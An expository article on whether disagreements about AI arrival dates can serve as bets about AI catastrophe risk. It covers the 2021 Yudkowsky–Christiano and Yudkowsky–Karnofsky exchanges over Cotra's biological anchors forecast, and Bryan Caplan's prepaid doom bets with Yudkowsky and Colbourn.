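# AI timeline disagreements as possible bets between alignment pessimists and moderates

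## Pessimists, moderates and what makes a disagreement bettable

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, including once it is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how likely a failure is to end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and about when AI powerful enough to cause one will arrive. Nobody can usefully settle the first disagreement by waiting to see, but people can bet on arrival dates. A bet about when advanced AI arrives might therefore stand in for a bet about whether it goes well. Whether it can depends on how a person's predicted dates relate to their estimate of the risk.

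### Three positions

Pessimists think that superhuman AI built with methods like today's would very probably end in catastrophe. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has been writing about the danger since the early 2000s. Another is Greg Colbourn, an investor who backs the campaign group PauseAI and who in 2024 put the chance of doom at about 90 percent if anyone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work humans do).

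Moderates put the chance of the same catastrophe at roughly 10 to 50 percent, but think alignment may well succeed. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and earlier worked on alignment at OpenAI, has argued this side against Yudkowsky at length. In 2023 he estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover. He also estimated a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete.

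Sceptics, such as the economist Bryan Caplan, put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at a few percent or less. Caplan (2017) called Yudkowsky's worry "fanciful", and Caplan (2026) still scoffed at it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

The line between pessimists and moderates is rough, partly because people's estimates change. Christiano has said that one of his might be 33 percent one day and 66 the next. Estimates also depend on what a person assumes others will do. Christiano gives a 15 percent chance of a takeover by human-built AI systems if people make realistic efforts to prevent it, and about 50 percent if they make none. If nobody ever makes any, he thinks an eventual takeover is 80 to 90 percent likely. Someone who shared all of his technical views but expected governments and companies to do nothing useful could therefore be a pessimist.

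### What a date is a date of

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some defined level of AI arrives. People usually quote only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and this can hide large disagreements. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2045, but one gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 5 percent. They would give the same median in a survey, yet both should be happy to bet each other on whether AGI arrives by 2030, at any odds between 3 to 1 and 19 to 1 against.

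When a deadline passes without AGI, a forecast also changes less than one might expect. Someone who gave AGI a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2035 would, if it hadn't arrived by 2030, still have 40 of the remaining 80 points on 2035, which is a 50 percent chance.

Writers also disagree about the "defined level", drawing the line for AGI in different places. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy instead used "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She defined this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, to 20 or 30 percent a year, if people used the technology wherever it was profitable. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in every domain that matters. Forecasters may disagree about whether all these levels will arrive within a year of each other or decades apart.

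The choice of milestone can decide a bet by itself. In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended, partly because regulation would keep most AI products from mattering much before then. A bet on growth statistics could therefore be settled against "transformative AI soon" even if he was right about everything.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found a starker case in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics in 2023. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median probability that it would exist by 2100 was 88 percent among the worried participants and 90 percent among the sceptics. The researchers also asked when AI would displace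 humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

### Splitting the risk in two

If AGI is the only source of catastrophe under discussion, then for any deadline T:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given AGI by T)

The last term is the conditional risk. A forecaster's timeline supplies the term before it. Three invented forecasters, all looking at 2035, make the consequences easier to see. (The example assumes that catastrophe, if it comes, follows AGI quickly.)

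| Forecaster | AGI by 2035 | Conditional risk | Catastrophe by 2035 | AGI by 2035 and no catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 95% | 57% | 3% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 12% | 48% |
| C | 13% | 95% | about 12% | under 1% |

A and C are pessimists and B is a moderate. A and B would accept the same bets on the date of AGI, so no result could favour one over the other, even though A thinks the world is more likely than not to end by 2035 and B does not. A bet on catastrophe by 2035 would separate A from B. But B and C give that catastrophe the same odds, even though C agrees with A about how deadly AGI is and only expects it later.

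Of the three outcomes in the table that people could bet on, only the last, AGI without catastrophe, separates B from both pessimists. If AGI has been built by 2035 without a catastrophe, B will have given that outcome sixteen times the probability that A did. Pessimists can only lose a bet on this outcome, because the catastrophe that would vindicate them would leave nobody alive to settle it.

Yudkowsky once took a bet of this kind. The *Bets registry* on the forum LessWrong lists a user named Unknown who paid him $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone designs a superintelligence without paying any attention to "Friendliness" (his word at the time for alignment) and the world does not end. Ignoring interest, he comes out ahead on average if the chance of that outcome is below 1 percent. The bet doesn't isolate his estimate of the conditional risk, because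 he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds a superintelligence or if the builder does attend to alignment. It also has no deadline, but it is much closer to the real dispute than a bet on dates.

The groups that Rosenberg and colleagues recruited seem like a more extreme, real-life version of A and B. They gave nearly the same odds on powerful AI by 2100, but one group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then was 20 percent, while the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Dividing the medians gives a crude estimate of the risk if powerful AI is built, roughly 23 percent and 0.13 percent, so for that milestone almost the whole gap comes from the conditional risk. For AI that displaces humans as the main force in the world, much of the same gap is a disagreement about dates, because the sceptics do not expect that until 2450. How much of a dispute about AI risk is about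 timelines therefore depends partly on which AI milestone is used.

### Four tests

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. Plenty of cruxes are useless for betting, and plenty of good bets are not cruxes. A bettable crux has to pass four tests:

1. The two sides give different odds.
2. The question resolves before the catastrophe in dispute.
3. The result would move beliefs about risk, and not only about dates.
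4. The winner can collect in a form worth having.

Financial markets offer a way to bet on AI dates that does well on most of these. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates whether or not the AI is aligned, since people who expect to be either far richer or dead have little reason to save. In their simplest calibration, the real rate equals the economy's growth rate plus 1 percent for impatience, so 2 percent growth implies a real rate of 3 percent and 30 percent growth implies 31 percent. An investor who expects AI sooner than the market does can trade on that and profit as soon as other investors come to agree, before any catastrophe. But the trade can't settle a disagreement about risk, because forecasters A and B would both make it, one expecting AI to kill people and the other expecting an economic boom.

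A pessimist who bets directly on the end of the world can't collect after winning, so Caplan has the optimist pay the pessimist in advance. In 2026, Caplan paid Colbourn $250. If there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030, Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation. If not, Colbourn will have had the use of the $250 in the meantime.

This solves the problem of payment but makes the bet somewhat less informative about what Colbourn believes. He gets $250 for certain and repays $500 if the world survives, so the terms considered alone favor him only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above 50 percent. However, he could in principle have borrowed the money elsewhere. A loan of $250 at 10 percent above inflation grows to about $366 in four years, and that debt also lapses if everyone dies. The ordinary loan is therefore cheaper whatever probability he gives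 to doom. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in response to Caplan's first such bet, with Yudkowsky in 2017, by asking whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Caplan described that bet as mainly one on real interest rates staying below 5.5 percent.

People have reasons to accept such terms. Colbourn has said of a similar bet in 2024 that banks would not lend to him on his irregular income, that he wanted to show he meant what he said, and that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than double the sum in 2028. These are sensible motives, but they make it hard to infer his probability of doom from the stakes. Caplan counters that pessimists who took their own view seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. His objection is fair against anyone whose only plan is to enjoy the time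 left, but weaker against someone who puts the odds of survival near even and would have to repay the debts if they survived.

### Keeping score in bits

Instead of betting money, forecasters can keep score by how much probability each gave to what actually happened. If one gave the outcome probability p and the other gave it q, the first gains log₂(p/q) bits of evidence over the second. One bit means the first gave the outcome twice the probability the second did, and two bits means four times. Bits from independent questions can be added together.

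In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) scored his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a 16 percent chance and Christiano 8. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84. The difference is fair because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so neither would deserve much credit for being right about that.

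The same arithmetic applies to the invented forecasters. If the world survives to 2035, with or without AGI, B gains about one bit over A, because B gave that outcome 88 percent and A gave it 43 percent. B gains nothing over C.

It is less clear how far an onlooker should update on one bit of evidence. Christiano at first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. He moved the remark to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question. The ratio compares two quick forecasts, which may not represent the worldviews behind them well.

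### Why both sides wanted bets in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano each suspected that the other's view made too few predictions anyone could check. In a 2018 essay, Christiano had argued that AI would have large and growing effects on the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. In the September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky replied that people who found such arguments convincing kept getting "caught flatfooted", for instance by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and by the language model GPT-3. Christiano answered that nobody could say this without making some kind of prediction of their own, and asked Yudkowsky for his. Yudkowsky said he could not tell what concrete predictions Christiano's view made, let alone which of them differed from his own.

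Yudkowsky and Christiano then spent part of an evening looking for a bet, and tried Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and roughly double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a huge leap within two, and offered to bet on more or less any outcome except Christiano's curve. But Christiano would not have been surprised by stagnation either, only by a big jump, and they did not agree on a way to measure how jumpy an income was.

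Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to a bet on whether the world economy would grow by 10 percent in a single year before doom. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky thought it hard to achieve. Their odds finally differed, but the timing was a problem. Christiano could win as soon as the growth figures came in, whereas Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended without such growth, or as Christiano put it, "you don't get to win until doom".

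By the end, Christiano had half accepted that the real disagreement, about whether AI crosses a sharp threshold into general intelligence, might imply few observable differences beforehand. He was content with that as long as Yudkowsky stopped claiming that events had confirmed his view. The argument later that year over Cotra's forecast at least involved a specific date.

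## The biological anchors exchange of 2021

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a long draft report that estimates when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI, with a central estimate of about 2050. Christiano was one of her technical advisers. In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a roughly 20,000-word essay arguing that no forecast of this type could work. He also thought her dates were too late. A leading pessimist and a major funder of AI safety work now disagreed in public about when AI would arrive, and the funder's side had already published its probabilities.

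### From brains to training runs

Researchers train a modern AI model by running it on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Training takes far more computation than using the finished model. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

Nobody knew how much training a transformative model would need, so Cotra looked for natural quantities that might help her estimate it. The main one was the computation done by the human brain, which she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, within a factor of about 100 either way. Human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, so she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. A neural network built like those of 2020 and using that much computation per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters,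 slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

The training requirement then comes from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it needs, which Cotra extrapolated from existing models. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. H is the horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether the model did well.

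Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A customer-service model can learn from each word it predicts, or at worst from each call, so its horizon is seconds or minutes. A model being trained to pick up new skills over several months might need those months before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Her estimates therefore range from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ FLOP for long ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 10³⁸ FLOP is about 300 trillion years of experience.

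Her other three anchors change or skip parts of this calculation. For the lifetime anchor, she treated a person's first 32 years, about a billion seconds, as the training run. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised the figure about a thousandfold, partly because training GPT-3 had already taken the equivalent of a hundred human lifetimes of reading.

For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Yudkowsky's essay has 10⁴³, but he was half-remembering somebody else's estimate from around 2006.)

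For the genome anchor, she kept the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but cut the parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that grow into brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. The table gives her weights. The genome total comes from Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

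| Anchor | Training compute in FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴, raised to about 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | about 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | between the short and long figures | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | unknown | 10% |

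These weights are judgement calls, though Cotra had evidence for some of them. She calculated that if the genome anchor were right, a mouse-sized model that could learn a new video game in an hour or so would cost only about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had built one. She also ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and partly discounted everything up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would probably have done it already.

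### From training runs to a year

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. Alexander noted that this was many times more money than existed. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would rise from around $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years up to 1 percent of GDP.

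On these assumptions, the budget first covers the cost of a 10³³ run in about 2040. By then the price of compute has halved eight times, and the requirement has also halved eight times at the midpoint of her range. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion, while the budget has grown to about $180 billion. While the trends last, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about two and a half years.

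Cotra did this for every anchor, combined the results, and got a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

These figures give the chance that somebody could afford enough compute by a given date to train a transformative model with contemporary methods, if prices, spending and algorithms stay on trend. Cotra expected them to overstate the chance of transformative AI itself for a year as close as 2025, because data, testing or regulation could easily delay it by a few years. She expected them to understate the chance for 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found some entirely different route. She decided that the errors roughly cancelled and that the curve could also serve as a central estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a later comparison with a forecasting tournament, gives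 about a 46 percent chance of affordable compute by 2050 and, separately, 2050 as her overall median for transformative AI.

Alexander tested how much the results depend on Cotra's choices by changing several at once. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, cut the maximum budget to 0.1 percent of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, faster algorithmic progress and a slower fall in prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but this is weak evidence that the results are robust, because some of his changes pulled the date forward and others pushed it back. The results varied much more when Cotra moved her own assumptions in one direction at a time. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 18 percent on her best guess, 2 percent on conservative assumptions and 45 percent on aggressive ones.

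### Compute, knowledge and the link between them

Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, based on the retina, the part of the brain scientists understood best. He projected that supercomputers would match this by around 2010, and in Yudkowsky's telling he therefore expected strong AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed on schedule, but no one had built strong AI by then.

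Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three things. The first is the available computing power, which follows a fairly steady curve. The second is how much people know about building minds, which nobody knows how to measure. The third is a function that gives the computing power needed to build AGI at any given level of knowledge. AGI arrives when the available power reaches the required power, so you can't predict the date from a graph of available power unless you also know how much is required. Moravec had carefully estimated one of the three, but Yudkowsky thought that "ignorance of any one of them" was enough to invalidate the forecast.

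Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec reasonably replies that an estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the forecast by only ten years at the pace of Moore's Law, so the forecast is still worth keeping. Cotra's model tolerates errors in the same way. But this helps only if the forecaster has chosen the right quantity and measured it badly, and Yudkowsky thought a brain's computation was the wrong quantity. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers have 20 watts to work with. That comparison looks silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expected the comparison of computation to look just as silly to someone who knew how brains and the first AGI used computation.

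Yudkowsky argued that Cotra was no better placed to foresee the next major change in AI methods than Moravec had been to foresee deep learning. Cotra did fix a specific mistake of Moravec's, who counted the computing power needed to run a brain but not the computing power needed to train one. But that mistake is obvious only in hindsight. In 1988 programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, without an enormous training phase. Even in 2007, the best entry for Netflix's $1 million machine-learning prize averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to turn more computing power into better results.

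He also tried to test her assumption about algorithms against history, and found its implications absurd. If better algorithms only halve the compute required every two or three years, he argued, then researchers using pre-2017 methods should have been able to match GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, with about twice its compute, and researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to reach professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

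Cotra replied in the essay's comments that her "requirement" meant what a good, well-funded team could achieve after a few years' work, so it already allowed for some invention. She did think such a team could have matched those systems somewhat earlier with more compute, though she wasn't sure how much more.

Christiano cited chess data showing that, with modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on compute. Modern hardware would have cut the bill by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But he added that the old algorithms basically couldn't be scaled up to modern strength. New ideas looked essential for reaching a level of play that nobody had reached before. AGI is more like reaching that new level, so on balance the chess results seem to support Yudkowsky's worry about the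 missing function, though they also show why a forecaster would start from hardware.

Yudkowsky's historical claim that the trick "never works" is weaker. Christiano found a passage in which Moravec expected the necessary computing power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030, and read him as predicting transformative effects between those dates. Another commenter pointed to a passage in the same book about human equivalence "in 40 years", meaning 2028. If that is the real forecast, it had not failed in 2021 and was close to what Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Christiano also asked what Yudkowsky was comparing the method with. To show that a forecasting method does badly, one has to name another that would have done better, and the essay has no such comparison.

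### Too late, or only unknowable?

Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents from Open Philanthropy ask how he could know that Cotra's dates were too late if nobody can know how much compute AGI requires.

He argued that the compute required to build AGI tends to fall because knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost. Rerunning evolution would take an absurd amount of computation. Gradient descent, the method by which today's networks learn, requires less, and three more decades of research would surely turn up something better still. An estimate based on the methods of 2020 should therefore be too high.

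This works only if the methods of 2020 could produce AGI with the estimated amount of compute, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. In that case, Cotra's figure is not an upper bound on the real requirement, which might be far higher until somebody discovers something new. His imaginary opponents tell him to choose. Either the 2020 methods would work with about the compute she estimated, and better ideas can only bring the date forward, or they might not work, and the date could be wrong in either direction.

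Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that" and split his claim in two. He argued that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive and, separately, that her dates were too late according to his own model of the world. These claims are consistent, but the three-factor argument, which takes up most of the essay, does not support the earlier date, which rests on a model he did not set out.

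Yudkowsky's argument that a later date isn't automatically more modest was stronger. A character called Humbali insists that anyone who might be wrong should spread his probability more widely, and so move towards 2050. Yudkowsky asks him about a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. That distribution is far more spread out, but it also implies something like 99 percent confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which doesn't sound modest. Being unsure of one's own view is no reason to move towards 2050 unless there is an independent reason to treat 2050 as the default.

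### A median without a year

Yudkowsky declined to give a probability for any year. He wrote that he had never tried to force a median out of himself, and that he considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that any numbers he stated might be worse than the intuitions behind them, and that he might end up trusting the numbers. He also thought that dwelling on timelines was bad for people's mental health, and worse for others than for him. Readers could not count on seeing his evidence either. Elsewhere in the essay, he discussed a technique that might make training cheaper and said he wouldn't draw attention to it if he thought it really promising, because he didn't want to make timelines shorter.

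He admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution "whose median seems to fall well before 2050". He also guessed, with three question marks, that if AI built by something like gradient descent ends the world, it probably does so before about 2040, because after that researchers would have had time to find a better method. He said he tried to make his own dates a little later, because events had tended to take longer than he expected.

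None of this can be usefully scored. If AGI had not arrived by 2035, or 2045, Yudkowsky could truthfully say that he never gave a year. Alexander noted that Yudkowsky didn't offer many numbers, and Christiano said it was hard even to locate the disagreement without knowing how good Yudkowsky thought his alternative was. Yudkowsky's own essay contains a good argument against this kind of vagueness. In 1999, at nineteen, he predicted a self-improving AI by 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015. He credits his younger self with being wrong plainly enough to notice, unlike people who hide behind dignified, wide distributions. By that standard, Cotra's forecast was hard to falsify, but Yudkowsky's median of "well before 2050", given without a distribution, is even harder to falsify.

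Yudkowsky had a real motive for keeping his own timeline private, as would anyone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone and that talk of short timelines speeds up its development. But he was also telling the public that someone else's dates were too late, and to make that claim he could have given a probability for a single year.

### Bounds and burdens of proof

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, responded within the month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He wrote that most of the critique attacks assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She didn't assume that deep learning would be the route to transformative AI. She argued that once somebody can afford to build it by one brute-force route, it becomes plausible that somebody will have built it by that route or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper bound on the date, and a new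 paradigm would only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

This reading avoids much of the three-factor argument. A bound requires knowing only that one expensive way of building AGI would work, not how AGI will actually be built. Karnofsky agreed that the real dispute was over whether it would work. Yudkowsky had called that assumption tentative and probably false. Karnofsky also thought it tentative, but probably true, at least for something fairly close to the GPT architecture and with decades to improve it. He complained that Yudkowsky had spent only a small part of the essay on it.

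In the comments on the reply, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi defended Yudkowsky. He argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence so differently that the computation one needs is little guide to how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that the difference doesn't matter if the claim is only that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did. Even the evolution anchor alone gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century. On the 20-watt comparison, he said he would also take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI had been improving steadily with power use and had reached insect-like abilities while using about as much power as an insect.

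Karnofsky had also published odds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, giving transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He said he could sympathise with other people's estimates of 10 to 50 percent for 2036, 25 to 75 percent for 2060, and one in three to 90 percent for 2100. Someone whose median forecast was 2037 might fall within all three ranges.

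The word "bounding", however, leaves it unclear whether the 2052 median was an upper bound or a best guess. If it was an upper bound, the best guess should be earlier. Cotra and Karnofsky kept their best guesses at about 2050 and 2060 because they adjusted toward later dates, partly for obstacles other than compute and partly because they thought that anyone predicting something so extraordinary carries a burden of proof. Karnofsky said that without this burden, his "mild surprise" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060 would normally mean a 60 to 65 percent chance of arrival by then. He also said that his case against shorter timelines rested mostly on the burden of proof and the lack of strong arguments for them. So a good part of the gap in dates came from a disagreement about what to assume in the absence of evidence, which more work on the anchors would not have resolved.

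Yudkowsky also suspected that the report's forecast had a sociological explanation. Under Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt, people always predict that strong AI is about thirty years away. A 2020 report with a median of 2050 fits that rule. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away, that several people had read the same report and arrived at fifteen years or less, and that "a few decades" had so far been a reasonable prediction.

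Alexander was uneasy for a similar reason. Cotra's anchors differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of her six models give dates within twenty years of 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and AI experts surveyed before the report came out had said 2062. These methods may have been converging on the truth, or everybody may have been settling on a date that sounded sensible. Part of the agreement among the models comes from arithmetic. If each factor of ten in compute is worth two or three years, a hundred-thousandfold disagreement changes the date by little more than a decade. That makes the agreement less suspicious, but also weaker evidence that any of the anchors is right.

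Alexander also asked whether compute might be the wrong thing to measure. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. In his subtitle, he called the method "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". That seems a fair description of the anchors as evidence about a particular year. Most of Yudkowsky's criticism does not undermine Karnofsky's more modest use of them, which was to argue against people who thought AI was nowhere close.

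### The bet nobody wrote

The following numbers were under discussion at the end of 2021. The brackets show Cotra's results under conservative and aggressive assumptions, and the ranges that Karnofsky could sympathise with.

| | Chance by 2036 | Even odds by | Chance by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 18% (2–45%) | 2052 | 80% (60–90%) |
| Karnofsky | at least 10% (10–50%) | 2060 | 67% (33–90%) |
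| Yudkowsky | none given | "well before 2050" | none given |

The obvious bet is on AGI by the end of 2036. Karnofsky guessed from the essay that Yudkowsky's median lay somewhere between 2025 and 2040. If it was 2036, Yudkowsky would give AGI by then a 50 percent chance, against Cotra's 18 percent, and both should have been glad to bet at odds of 2 to 1 against it. On a logarithmic score, Yudkowsky would gain about 1.5 bits on Cotra if AGI arrived in time, and she would gain about 0.7 bits on him if it didn't.

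So the two sides' odds probably differed, as the first of the four tests requires, but only one side had stated its odds. The size of the gap also depends on which of Cotra's estimates is used. Under her aggressive assumptions she gave 45 percent, which would have left almost no disagreement to bet on.

The bet does worse on the second test, which requires it to resolve before the catastrophe. Cotra's milestone was a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and Yudkowsky expected the world to end without one. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky preferred a different milestone, AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. AI could reach that milestone before it had any effect on growth, which would have made the bet fairer. But Yudkowsky might still have died very soon after winning, so to pass the fourth test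 the other side would have had to pay him in advance.

It fails the third test outright. Nothing in Cotra's calculation depends on whether transformative AI would be safe, and AGI in 2030 would be no evidence that it would kill anyone. AGI in 2030 would not have refuted her method either, because someone could get almost any date from it by changing the distribution over compute. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that he used her framework but replaced her six anchors with his own distribution.

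Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-style models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 offered a better bet. Karnofsky expected something close to that architecture to be a strong contender for transformative AI, so the two at least leaned in opposite directions. The question could have been settled within a few years, while the winner could still collect. It also had some bearing on risk, since it touches on whether AI becomes general gradually, through scale, or crosses a sharp threshold after some new insight. Yudkowsky and Christiano had failed to turn that disagreement into a bet that September. An early plateau would have favoured the threshold view, at least slightly.

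The terms would have been hard to write, though. Yudkowsky's guess was about "the exact GPT architecture" and "current gradient descent techniques", so after almost any later success he could have said that somebody had changed one or the other. He had also described the plateau as the level at which GPT-4 would perform, and GPT-4 did not yet exist. Karnofsky was thinking of decades of improvement, so he could have accepted an early plateau without giving up much. They would have needed to agree on a benchmark, a compute budget and a list of permitted changes, and neither proposed any.

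Karnofsky named two propositions he would not bet on. One was that a new paradigm would be dominant by 2040, even if AGI had arrived by then. The other was that the first AGI, if it came in the next few decades, would use software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain's. Yudkowsky seemed to believe something like both. But nobody can settle either until AGI exists, and Yudkowsky expects betting to end at about that time.

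The main reason no bet followed is probably that neither man thought a date would test what he cared about. Yudkowsky was attacking a way of thinking, and he would have thought it just as bad if it had happened to give the right year. Karnofsky said that anyone who had short timelines for reasons unrelated to biology would find nothing in the report to change their mind. Yudkowsky's dislike of naming years can't be the whole explanation, because he had taken a bet against Caplan in 2017 with a 2030 deadline.

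## The dates Yudkowsky has given, and his 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of January 1, 2030. People who want to know Yudkowsky's timeline often start with this bet because it gives a date and a price, which he rarely does.

The bet began half as a joke. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had been on his side both times. Caplan kept winning his public bets, so Yudkowsky decided to exploit both streaks by getting him to bet that the world would survive.

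Yudkowsky warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his, but allowed that they might draw conclusions from the deadline. When he jokingly imagined what to ask of Caplan's luck, survival until 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably request. This hints at a short timeline, though he was only reporting what came to mind during a joke. In a strategy update the same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that its researchers, in aggregate, saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by, for example, 2035. It doesn't seem to have published the individual estimates, so Yudkowsky's may have been quite different.

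### What the price implies

Yudkowsky received $100 and agreed to repay $200 if AI had not ended the world before 2030. Ignoring interest, his expected repayment would equal the $100 he received if he gave AI a 50 percent chance of ending the world by then. One commenter on a 2025 LessWrong thread accordingly called it an even-odds bet.

But the repayment was thirteen years away. At 3 percent interest above inflation, $100 grows to 100 × 1.03¹³, or about $147. The break-even point is then:

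147 = 200 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 27 percent

The answer depends heavily on the interest rate.

| Interest rate above inflation | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

The last row is the threshold Caplan had in mind when he called it mainly a bet on interest rates.

Even the 27 percent figure assumes that Yudkowsky had no cheaper way to raise $100. As with Colbourn, an ordinary loan at less than 5.5 percent above inflation would have suited him better than the bet, whatever value he gave to p, and so would using his own savings. If his savings were earning 3 percent, spending $100 of them in 2017 would have left him $147 poorer in 2030, while the bet would have left him owing $200.

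Caplan's reason to take the bet also doesn't depend on how likely doom is. If he had invested the $100 at 3 percent instead, AI doom would have wiped out the investment too. Compared with investing, he gains about $53 if the world survives and loses nothing if it doesn't. He said he would happily have taken the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it did.

Whenever the optimist pays first, the bet works like a loan to the pessimist. So if the terms are better than a bank's, they should attract a sceptic as much as a pessimist. If the terms are worse, a pessimist's choice to take or refuse the bet is evidence about their probability of doom only once they have run out of cheaper credit.

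Sumner, who had raised the loan objection, accepted that the bet might still be worthwhile as a way to put two well-known intellectuals on record. That seems right, although Yudkowsky gave a deadline but no probability.

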